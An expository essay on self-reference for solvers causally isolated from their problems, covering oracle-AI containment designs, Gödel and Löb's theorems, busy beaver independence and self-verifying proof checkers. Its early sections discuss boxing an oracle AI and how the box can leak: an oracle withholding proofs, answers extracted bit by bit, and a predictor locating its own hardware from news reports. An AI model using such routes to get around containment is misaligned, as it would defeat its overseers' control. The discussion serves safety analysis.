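# Logical self-reference in problem domains that are causally isolated from the solver

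## Causal isolation, logical dependence and what counts as a self-model

Logical self-reference occurs when a sentence, proof or program refers to itself, or when a question refers to the system that has to answer it. "This sentence is false" is a familiar example. A less familiar one occurs when a machine that answers mathematical questions is asked about its own axioms, its code or the answer it is about to give. This requires no causal connection between the machine and the question, because axioms and programs are mathematical objects, and a question in pure mathematics can refer to them just as it can refer to prime numbers.

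AI safety researchers encountered the problem through an old proposal to build a powerful system, called an oracle, that only answers questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, count existing computer algebra programs, which differentiate functions or solve equations on request, as primitive oracles for mathematics. It is not obvious that restricting an oracle to mathematics prevents questions about the oracle itself from arising, or makes them harmless when they do, even though such an oracle seems about as detached from the world as a machine can be.

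### Solvers and isolated problems

The *solver* is the system that receives a problem and returns an answer, a proof or a probability. The *problem domain* consists of the objects and facts that the problem is about. A solver is *causally isolated* from a problem domain when its output cannot change those facts and the problem does not involve its hardware.

A chess engine is a clear example of a solver that is causally isolated from its problem domain. If it is asked whether White can force mate in five moves from a given position, the rules of chess determine the answer, the engine's reply doesn't change the position, and no piece on the board represents the processor. The same is true of a prover for arithmetic, since 7919 is prime whether or not the machine is running. Steven Byrnes (2019), in the discussion under his post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, describes a chess program as searching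 only through "Algorithm Land", the realm of variables and functions, rather than the real world of atoms and transistors, where even an ingenious move is an ordinary pattern of switching.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use a similar example, in which a person named Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. The standard mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, which weighs every computable environment it might be facing and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as acting on its environment from outside. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential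 Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, explain that under this dualism the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment contains no information about the agent apart from those actions.

A mathematical problem can break that last condition. In one respect a prover is more detached than Alexei, because his button presses change the game, while nothing a prover prints changes a theorem. But a causally isolated problem domain can still contain information about the solver. For example, somebody can encode the prover's program as a number and ask a question about that number without breaking the isolation.

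Causal isolation in this sense is also much weaker than sealing a machine off. A proof can change what its readers do next, and the computer still draws power and gives off heat. One reader of Byrnes's post objected that the boundary around Algorithm Land exists only in our models of the machine. The reader imagined a program that tries to fill memory with zeros and ends up flooding the internet with traffic, even though it has no representation of an outside world. Information can also leak inwards. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even highly abstract puzzles carry some trace of the people who designed them. Both worries matter for containing a machine, but neither implies that the machine can affect whether 7919 is prime.

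### Dependence without a signal

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe two calculators that are both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other will show it too, though no signal passes between them. The agreement does not require a shared history, because it would still hold if the calculators were on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this relation with causal dependence and coincidence. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's display depends causally on that calculator. A pink calculator in Paris and a pink one in Tokyo match by coincidence, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the Parisian had bought a green one.

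Ordinary causal diagrams do not represent the agreement between two calculators that perform the same calculation. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) uses the example of two ancient calculators loaded with the same multiplication, where the unknown is the parity of the third digit of the result. A causal network with one node for each display and no arrow between them treats the two parities as independent, as likely to differ as to match. Adding nodes for the machines' physical states does not fix this, because the network makes the displays independent again once those states are known. Yet a person who knows exactly what is loaded into each machine, but has not done the multiplication, is sure that the machines agree on the third digit without knowing what it is. The network does not represent this agreement because it has no node for the calculation itself.

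*Logical dependence* is this relation when one of the things related is a solver. The correct answer to a question varies with what the solver's algorithm outputs, because of mathematics and with no physical influence between them. Suppose someone asks a calculator what a distant machine running the same program displays for 6288 + 1048. The right answer is 7336. If the shared program failed to carry, the right answer would be 7226, and the calculator being asked would also output 7226 for the sum.

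The word "varies" is problematic because a given program has only one possible output on a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory requires an agent to suppose that a fixed function had a different output, which is mathematically impossible, and they admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, avoids the problem in most cases by taking "the solver's program" to mean whichever program the solver happens to run. The solver could have run a different program, so the supposition is as ordinary as the one about the calculator that fails to carry. This solution doesn't work for an agent that is certain it runs one particular function, whatever that function outputs, and Kocurek thinks that artificial agents with access to their own source code might be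 in that position. The need to suppose something impossible therefore remains only for a solver that already has some knowledge of itself.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) attacks the notion of "the same algorithm" with the example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The foreign machine runs a different algorithm if the sign means the same there as it does here, but the same algorithm if its users read the sign the opposite way. MacAskill concludes that no fact about the hardware decides between these. The objection has force against a decision theory that must find copies of an algorithm in the physical world. It has much less force against mathematical questions, which specify a program by its code, because whether two listings are identical or compute the same function has a definite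 answer, however hard it is to find. MacAskill's doubt still applies to whether a physical machine runs a given listing, which depends on how its users agree to read its display.

Logical dependence can arise among AI systems in ordinary ways. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, several systems may be instances of one base model, or they may separately arrive at the same solution to a task.

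### Four meanings of "self-model"

Whether a solver needs a model of itself depends on what one means by the phrase, which covers at least four different things.

The weakest is *self-description*, in which the solver represents an object that is in fact itself, whether or not it also represents that fact. For example, a prover might work through a numbered archive of programs, trying to decide which of them eventually halt, and program 4,817 might be the prover's own code. The prover analyzes that program's loops and branches as it would any other's, without representing the code as its own.

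If the prover's premises also include the statement that program 4,817 is the one carrying out this search, the prover has *self-recognition*, meaning that it represents that program as itself. This addition may be useless for the task, since whether a program halts does not depend on which prover examines it. It may also matter a good deal, because it lets the prover combine facts about program 4,817 with facts about what the prover has done so far.

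*Self-location* means that the solver represents itself as a physical process at some place in the world. In Byrnes's example, a predictive system might represent that it is a predictive model and that it probably runs on some hardware somewhere. It could then go through news stories about AI projects to work out which hardware. The prover with the archive has no such belief, even after it has recognised itself, because its code is identified by a number that gives no physical location.

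A solver makes *strategic use of self-knowledge* when it chooses its output based on what follows from giving that output. The standard illustration is the twin prisoner's dilemma. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, know that they reason in the same way, and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes, recommends defecting, and twins who follow it get $1,000 each. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the agent asks which conclusion her reasoning should reach. If she concludes that she should cooperate, her twin does too, so she cooperates. Philosophers still dispute which theory is right,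 but the example does not depend on the answer, because the cooperating agent chooses her output based on what it implies about her twin's output, which she cannot influence.

She does not need to know which room she is in, so strategic use does not require self-location. Self-location can also occur without strategic use. As another reader argued under Byrnes's post, a system that selects its text by predicted consequences is an agent whether or not its memory contains a statement about the computer it runs on, and adding that statement to a plain predictor would not by itself make it an agent.

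### Two designs that rely on isolation

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky develops his design through a dialogue. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice proposes sealing it in a chamber on the Moon, then running it inside layers of simulation with no information about the hardware, then limiting its answers to a few bits. She ends with a machine that outputs proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics) of theorems fixed in advance. A verifier checks the proofs and returns 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. *Relevant limited AI* describes a close variant in which the verifier discards the proof and the oracle does not have the verifier's exact code. The people outside learn only that the theorem is provable.

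If the verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, the oracle cannot pass off an unprovable statement as a theorem. A 1 means that a proof exists, but a 0 may mean that there is none, that the oracle did not find one, or that it withheld one. One commenter on Arbital's copy of *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* wrote that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. The same commenter compared the box to a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, and noted that a user can recover the solution one bit at a time from yes-or-no replies, by asking whether one exists that starts with 1, or with 0.

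Bob grants that the complete system might work but calls it useless. Alice answers that it could tell them whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis was an open problem when Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reported that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

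The checking was much like Alice's box. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and several checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. The log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives one independently written checker's result as the single word "accepts". Unlike in Alice's example, nobody burned the proof, so mathematicians can now search it for new ideas. Bob tells Alice that most of the work in his own field lies in thinking up the theorems, and that a box that takes only predetermined ones doesn't help with that. His complaint is compatible with such proofs having value.

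Byrnes's oracle, by contrast, takes in data about the real world, such as the whole internet, and builds a model that predicts missing pieces of the data. Its own computer and the effects of its earlier answers are part of that world, so its problem domain is not causally isolated. Byrnes instead restricts the solver's world model. He calls a system *self-unaware* if its world model does not contain the system, any part of it or any of its consequences as specially marked entities. Suppose it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. Its world model may well include news reports of an AI project on that supercomputer, and possibly the project's source code, but nothing in the model marks the project as "me". In the terms above, Byrnes permits self-description and tries to rule out the other three.

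Byrnes's first example of a self-unaware system was any system that takes its inputs, runs a deterministic computation with no further input, and gives an output. He reasoned that a function has the same value whichever machine computes it, and even if no machine does. He later added a note saying that this example was wrong under the definition he used in the rest of the post. A program whose output is fully determined by its input can still represent itself while computing that output. Byrnes also corrected a second example, an imaginary hypercomputer that searches all computable hypotheses for the one that best predicts the internet. The search procedure may have no self-model, but the predictor it selects might. Some of his readers doubted that anyone could stop a strong predictor from coming to recognise itself.

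The example he abandoned is very close to the isolated solver, since it takes inputs, runs a fixed computation and returns an output. Isolation therefore doesn't determine whether the solver has a self-model or what the questions are about. Someone could ask the provability oracle to prove that ZF is consistent, meaning that its axioms never lead to a contradiction, and those are the axioms the oracle reasons from. (Löb's theorem, from 1955, restricts what a theory can prove about its own proofs.) Someone could also ask whether the verifier ever accepts an invalid proof, or what a program with the oracle's own code will print. Physical safeguards such as sealed chambers and thermite don't rule out any of these questions. If the problem refers to the solver, is causal isolation enough, or must the solver model itself?

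## Asking a prover whether its own axioms are consistent

Yudkowsky's oracle handles facts about numbers and sets. The consistency of ZF is a claim about proofs, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that it can also be expressed as a claim about numbers, and that if ZF is consistent, this claim has no proof in ZF. The argument is easiest to follow for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

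### How arithmetic can be about proofs

PA has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every formula: if the formula holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. None of these axioms is about proofs, so we first have to turn formulas into numbers. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the formula "0=0" can have the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 lets us read the symbols back from the exponents. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it gets a code in the same way. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, points out that the details of the scheme don't matter so long as a machine can do the coding.

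Let T be any theory whose proofs a machine can check. Whether the number x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y is a relation between two numbers, and a program can decide it by checking the proof line by line. Even a small fragment of PA can carry out each such check. The *provability predicate* Prov(y) means that some x codes a proof of y. This is harder to handle, because T can confirm that a sentence has a proof by checking that proof, but to confirm that it has none, T would have to rule out infinitely many candidates. The sentence Con(T) expresses the consistency of T by stating that no number codes a proof of "0=1". It has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, which also claims that no number passes a certain mechanical test.

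The other ingredient is the *fixed-point lemma*. For any formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence G such that T proves "G if and only if F holds of the code of G". To construct G, let d be the function that takes the code n of a formula containing x and returns the code of the sentence obtained by replacing x with the numeral n. Let D(x) be the formula F(d(x)), let k be the code of D(x), and let G be D(k). Then G is F(d(k)). Since k is the code of D(x), d(k) is the code of D(k), which is G. T proves that d(k) equals the code of G, so it proves the equivalence.

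G contains the number k and instructions for a calculation whose result is G's own code, but no word like "this" or "I".

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let F mean "not provable in T". The lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent, in T, to "G is not provable in T". If T proved G, it would therefore also prove that G is not provable. But it would prove that G is provable too, because the proof of G can be checked within T. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G.

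That argument uses only elementary facts about proofs, and PA is strong enough to carry it out. So PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G is unprovable in PA, and therefore prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent theory with machine-checkable proofs and enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. It applies to PA, ZF, and ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice).

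If PA is sound, it doesn't prove that it is inconsistent either, since that theorem would be false. A prover that works from PA's axioms therefore never finds a proof of either answer, and keeps searching until somebody stops it.

A fuller derivation depends on three properties of provability. Write □A for "T proves A".

- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

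P1 holds because T can check any particular proof. P2 holds because adding one line to a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A gives a proof of B. P3 is P1 proved inside T, and for PA that proof takes about a dozen tedious pages.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the reverse of Gödel's sentence, one that is equivalent to its own provability. Is it provable? Martin Löb answered in 1955 that it is, by proving something more general. *Löb's theorem* states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The proof resembles an old joke about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that the sentence is true. Then what it claims holds, and so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what the sentence claims. So it is true, and Santa Claus exists. With "provable" in place of "true", the joke becomes a valid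 argument, though it needs the premise that T proves □A → A. T proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → A), where the fixed-point lemma supplies the sentence S.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 1 by P1.
3. □S → □(□S → A), from line 2 by P2.
4. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 3 by P2 again.
5. □S → □□S, by P3.
6. □S → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → A, from line 6 and the premise □A → A.
8. S, from line 7 and line 1 read from right to left.
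9. □S, from line 8 by P1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument uses the premise only at line 7. Without the premise, it stops at line 6, where T has shown only that if S is provable, then so is A.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is "0=1". T refutes 0=1, so T proves that "0=1 is not provable in T" is equivalent to "if 0=1 is provable in T, then 0=1". If T proves its own consistency, it also proves that conditional, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0=1. Löb's theorem is more general because it covers every sentence S, not only contradictions, and shows that T proves "if S is provable in T, then S" only when T proves S.

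### A question that does not mention the axioms

Someone who knows logic might recognise Con(ZFC) and set it aside, but the same question can be posed in a form that shows no sign of its origin. A Turing machine is a very simple computer with an endless tape and a finite table of states, and the number of states measures the size of its program. Such a machine can list the consequences of ZFC one after another and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency.

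Such a machine has to contain the rules of logic and the axioms of set theory. Aaronson estimated in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that a direct attempt would need millions of states. Adam Yedidia gave an explicit machine with 340,943 states in his thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015). Yedidia and Aaronson reduced the count to 7,910 in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), though Aaronson's announcement gives 7,918.

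Both machines use a statement that the logician Harvey Friedman devised about what he calls order-invariant graphs. This takes far less code than working through the axioms of ZFC would. The smaller machine also writes a compact program onto its own tape and then interprets it. The interpreter takes up about 4,000 states, but this method still reduced the total roughly tenfold, and storing the program more densely reduced it by up to another factor of five.

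A prover given this machine's table would face a question about graphs or, more realistically, a list of several thousand states with no obvious meaning. If the prover works from ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, it will never prove that the machine runs forever. The machine does run forever if a stronger theory called SRP is consistent. SRP adds to ZFC a large cardinal axiom, which asserts the existence of infinite sets so big that ZFC cannot prove they exist. One of Aaronson's readers suggested simulating the machine in the hope that it would halt and refute ZFC. Another pointed out that a halt would refute only SRP. Yedidia and Aaronson had run the machine for about a day without a halt, but this is very weak evidence, because a machine they built with the same tools to test whether all perfect squares are below 5 took more than an hour to reach 9.

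According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman has never published the proof on which the 7,910-state machine relies. Stefan O'Rear avoided relying on it within weeks by writing a program that searches directly for a contradiction in a system equivalent to ZFC, as Aaronson reported in *Three announcements*. O'Rear's first machine had 1,919 states and a later one had 748. By August 2025 the record was 432, and in October 2026 it fell four times in eleven days, with ChatGPT helping to find two of the machines. The smallest known machine has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026 and used Claude to formalise the result in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. ZF and ZFC are interchangeable here because they prove that the same machines run forever.

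A machine with 215 states and two tape symbols has a table of 430 entries. Mathematicians have settled the behaviour of every two-symbol machine with up to five states, so the smallest one whose behaviour can't be settled in ZF has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson conjectured that 20 states are enough for ZF, and 10 for PA.

Even a request for a single number can require a prover to settle whether its own axioms are consistent. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a blank tape. Given the value of BB(215), one could in principle run Reshetnikov's machine for that many steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that ZF is consistent. So ZF, if consistent, can't prove what BB(215) is. Oscar Cunningham noticed that PA can prove ZF consistent if we add one true equation giving the value of such a number.

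No program can screen out questions of this kind for every machine before they reach the prover. Suppose a program could always tell whether a sound theory leaves a machine's halting undecided. If the theory leaves it undecided, the machine runs forever, because a theory with enough arithmetic can prove that any halting machine halts by tracing its steps. If the theory decides it, a search through all proofs will eventually find the answer. Together, the program and the search would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

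### Does it help the prover to know that the axioms are its own?

Suppose three provers use the axioms of ZFC. The first has no information about which axioms it uses. The second has a correct record that they are the axioms of ZFC, so it has self-recognition in the relevant sense. The third runs on different hardware in another country, and its programmers have never heard of the other two. If ZFC is consistent, none of the three will prove that it is, or that the 215-state machine runs forever. Gödel's theorem is about what follows from the axioms, and that doesn't depend on which prover derives it or what information the prover has about itself.

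Self-recognition could make a difference only by giving the prover a premise with new mathematical content. "I use the axioms of ZFC" has no such content, since it links a machine to a theory and implies nothing about numbers. "My axioms are consistent" does, but if "my axioms" means ZFC, a prover that accepts this premise is now working in the stronger theory ZFC + Con(ZFC), whose consistency it can't prove. A prover with no self-model could do the same by adding Con(ZFC) as an axiom.

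The fixed-point lemma makes it possible to write the new axiom so that "my axioms" includes the axiom itself. A theory that includes PA and this axiom proves its own consistency in one line, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

People are in much the same position. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that nobody can consistently claim to see with certainty that a list of axioms is correct and also believe that the list contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency doesn't follow from the axioms. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued from results like this that human minds can do something no machine can. In the comments under *Incompleteness ex machina* (2018), Aaronson answers that human mathematicians aren't absolutely certain of unproven consistency claims either. If a mathematician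 does accept Con(ZFC), a programmer could give a machine the same axiom.

If the oracle returned a 1 for the consistency of ZF, the people outside would learn that ZF is inconsistent, unless the proof checker had a bug. This is because ZF proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to believe it, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent.

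### Stronger theories

ZFC proves that PA is consistent, because it proves that the set of whole numbers exists and satisfies PA's axioms, and nothing can satisfy contradictory axioms. Adding large cardinal axioms to ZFC allows a similar proof that ZFC is consistent. An ordinary prover can find these proofs if it has the stronger axioms, but they hardly reassure anyone who doubted the weaker theory, because the stronger theory contains it.

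In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to prove strong theories consistent within a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof for ZFC in any weak theory whose proofs ZFC can reproduce, since ZFC would then prove its own consistency. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof for PA comes closer to Hilbert's goal than the proof in ZFC does. It uses only weak arithmetic and a principle of induction along an ordering called ε₀, which is much longer than the sequence of whole numbers. PA proves the principle for every shorter initial part of the ordering, but not for the whole ordering.

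Someone who trusts ZFC can add Con(ZFC) as an axiom, then add the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on. After all the finite stages, they can take the union of the theories and start again from there. A machine can still list the union's axioms, so the union cannot prove its own consistency.

In 1939 Turing proved that every true sentence of the form "no number passes this mechanical test" can be proved in some such sequence, just one stage after the first infinite union. In 1962 Solomon Feferman added stronger axioms at each stage, which say that whatever the previous theory proves is true, and showed that every true sentence of arithmetic can be proved this way.

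This result does not defeat Gödel's limit, because the proof depends on how one describes the infinite union. The description has to be a program that lists the theories in the union, and many programs can list the same ones. Turing chose a program with the disputed sentence built into it. As long as no number has passed the test, the program lists only the finite stages, as intended. If a number does pass, the program also adds the next theory, which asserts the union's consistency. The union would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in the next theory, which has the union's consistency as an axiom and therefore proves that no number passes the test. But the program describes the intended union only if the disputed sentence is true, so anyone who wants to rely on the proof must already know that the sentence is true.

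A solver that chooses its own new axioms also needs them to be more than consistent. Aaronson's example is ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem this theory is too, but it proves the false statement that the 215-state machine halts. Aaronson therefore requires that all the consequences of new axioms for ordinary arithmetic be true. No algorithm can infallibly choose axioms that settle every question of ordinary arithmetic.

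### Weak theories that prove their own consistency

Deriving Gödel's theorem requires a theory that can reason about combining short proofs into longer ones. The numerical codes of proofs grow quickly, and a theory that can't show that large numbers exist may not be able to show that the combined proof has a code. Since the 1990s Dan Willard has used this gap to build theories that prove their own consistency. The titles of his papers listed in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) describe the main restriction. These theories can prove that addition is a total function, meaning that any two numbers have a sum, but they can't prove the same of multiplication.

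Willard's systems contain an axiom that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent. Besides giving up multiplication, Willard limits the axiom in the systems with total addition to proofs by semantic tableaux, a method with no step for using a lemma. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), a survey, notes that consistency claims about such "cut-free" proofs generally behave differently from Gödel's. Fedor Pakhomov gives another example, constructed differently, in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019).

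These theories show that the second theorem doesn't rule out self-reference as such. They are a poor choice for a mathematical oracle, though, since a theory that can't prove that every two numbers have a product can't carry out much of ordinary number theory. A theory's proof of its own consistency is also no evidence that it is consistent, because the proof only repeats an axiom, and an inconsistent system could have the same axiom. The reason to believe Willard's systems are consistent is that Willard proved it in ordinary mathematics, outside those systems.

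### Does PA already prove its consistency in another form?

Sergei Artemov has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that Con(PA) is the wrong sentence for logicians to try to prove in PA. If PA is consistent, then for each particular number n it proves "n does not code a proof of 0=1", since this requires only a finite check of n. Artemov takes the consistency of PA to be this infinite list of sentences. Con(PA) combines them into one sentence that begins "for every x", which he argues in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) makes it too strong. PA's axioms also hold in nonstandard models, which contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and there "every x" includes those elements. Con(PA) is false in some of these models because an extra element behaves like the code of a proof of 0=1, although it corresponds to no actual finite proof.

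To prove the whole list, Artemov uses what he calls a *selector proof*. It consists of a function s that computes, for each n, a PA proof of the nth sentence, together with a single PA proof that s always succeeds. Any given proof contains finitely many formulas, so their complexity is bounded. PA cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. The function uses the definition for the right level to produce an argument that PA's axioms at that level are true and that its rules preserve truth. Every line of the given proof is therefore true, so the last line can't be 0=1, which is false.

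Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but says it rules out only those selector proofs in which all the outputs of s use the same finite set of PA's axioms. Harald Grobner has extended the method to ZF in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026). Artemov also concludes that no logical barrier prevents automated provers from verifying themselves.

Other logicians were sceptical from the start. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, recalled that Michael Detlefsen had argued long before that Con(PA) doesn't properly express consistency, but that the argument hadn't convinced him. Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, saw nothing new in the central observation. Every PA proof uses only a limited amount of induction, and logicians already knew that PA proves the consistency of each fragment of itself with limited induction. Heck added that a system that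 accepts this sort of schema as a proof is stronger than PA, and that Hilbert needs a proof that this stronger system is consistent. Artemov replies that selector proofs add no theorems to PA, because PA already proves each sentence in the schema.

Heck's more damaging point concerns inconsistent theories. For any theory T with a little arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA proves that T proves every sentence of the form "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in T". This holds even if T is PA with 0=1 added as an axiom. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including these sentences. If T is consistent, no n codes such a proof, and T can confirm this for each n by calculation. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that Heck had taken up a notion that Artemov had discussed only to reject. In a later paper, he describes a selector built on Heck's pattern and calls it gerrymandered.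 He requires an ordinary mathematical proof of consistency first, and then uses the selector proof to check that the ordinary proof uses nothing beyond PA. He also points out that the traditional view relies on informal judgment too, because it has to exclude artificial consistency sentences that PA does prove.

In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) doesn't take sides on what consistency means, but he shows how much a selector proof establishes. A theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W = T, T only has to prove the trivial statement "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". The same result implies that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each noticed.

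Requiring an ordinary proof answers the charge that Artemov's argument is a trick, but it doesn't give a prover's user the reassurance they would want. Suppose PA were inconsistent and the number c coded a proof of 0=1. Artemov's function would still output a valid PA proof that c codes no such proof. The user could conclude from that output that c is harmless only by trusting PA, which was in question. Artemov correctly answers that the ordinary mathematical proof would fail if PA were inconsistent. But then the reassurance comes from a person's judgment that the ordinary proof is sound, and a machine's acceptance of its formal version doesn't replace that judgment.

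Neither side expects a prover that works from PA to prove the single sentence Con(PA). But any proof it prints uses only finitely many axioms, and it can prove in PA that those axioms, taken by themselves, are consistent.

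## Asking whether the proof checker accepts falsehoods

Gödel's second theorem concerns axioms and rules, but the people outside Alice's box rely on a program to apply them, and the program may have bugs. A buggy checker for a consistent theory could accept an invalid proof of 0=1. A correct checker would also accept a proof of 0=1 if the theory were inconsistent, because that proof would be valid.

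Let T be the theory, and let Accepts(p, A) mean that the checker accepts the file p as a proof of the sentence A. The checker is sound if, for every p and A, Accepts(p, A) implies that p codes a proof of A in T. Soundness relates two mechanical tests and can hold whether or not T is consistent, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent T from proving it. "The checker never accepts a proof of 0=1" is a different claim, which follows from soundness and Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. If T proves that the checker is sound and accepts every valid proof, then T also proves that this claim is equivalent to Con(T), so a consistent T can't prove the claim.

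A checker is finite code, so people can read it, test it and prove theorems about it, and one wrongly accepted file is enough to show that it is unsound. Designers make a checker easier to verify by keeping the part that must be correct small. A proof assistant, which is a program for writing and checking formal proofs, usually sends every proof through a *kernel* that applies the basic rules of the logic. If the kernel is sound, bugs elsewhere in the system can make it reject a valid proof but can't make it accept an invalid one.

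### Verifying a checker inside its own logic

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all functions and all properties as well as all numbers. Its kernel has about 400 lines of code. In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of this kernel. He described the kernel's rules inside the logic, gave each sentence a meaning in terms of sets, and proved that the rules derive only true sentences from true ones. The proof needs a collection of sets large enough to interpret everything the logic can express. The logic can't prove that such a collection exists, because it would then prove its own consistency.

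Harrison got around this in two ways. First, he weakened the logic under examination by removing its axiom of infinity. Full higher-order logic can prove that finite sets are enough to interpret what is left. Second, he kept the logic intact and added an axiom to the verifying system, which states that a much larger collection of sets exists. Neither result would persuade someone who doubts higher-order logic itself, but both help against programming errors. A rule that fails to distinguish two variables with the same name is wrong with or without infinite sets, and either proof would fail when it reached that rule. Harrison's model left out the rules for introducing definitions, and it matched the real code only approximately.

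Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens went further in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016). Working in HOL4, a close relative of HOL Light, they proved that the rules for definitions are sound too, and they made the existence of the large collection of sets an explicit assumption. They also produced a working kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that the kernel follows the rules. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a complete proof assistant modelled on HOL Light. They proved, down to the machine code, that every theorem the running program outputs is valid in higher-order logic. Users still have to trust HOL4, which checked that proof, and trust that the processor behaves like its mathematical model.

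Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) are harder to verify because they use dependent type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. The kernel has to compute with such programs to check a proof, so anyone verifying the kernel has to consider whether those computations end. The MetaRocq project has used Rocq to verify a checker for most of Rocq's core theory. It takes as an axiom that the computations always end, because a proof of that would also establish that the theory is consistent. Verification can still reveal many other errors, and the project has found a bug in Rocq.

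Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a proof checker for Lean that is itself written in Lean. It is 20% to 50% slower than the official C++ kernel, but it can check all of Mathlib and its own source code. Some computations in Lean are known not to end, so the checker gives up after 1,000 nested calls to certain functions, a limit that no proof in Mathlib exceeds.

Carneiro has verified the main body of this checker for a fixed set of definitions. He has not yet verified how it adds new definitions or handles inductive types, which Lean uses for numbers, lists and trees. The verification also relies on some conjectures about Lean's type theory. Carneiro had published proofs of several of them, but a technical lemma in that earlier work turned out to be wrong. His earlier argument that Lean is consistent can be made without the faulty lemma, assuming ZFC and, for each number n, the existence of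 n inaccessible cardinals, a kind of large cardinal. This argument doesn't directly cover all the features that Lean 4 added, and POPL's *Lean4Lean* (2026), the abstract of a January talk, notes that nobody had formalised the soundness proof.

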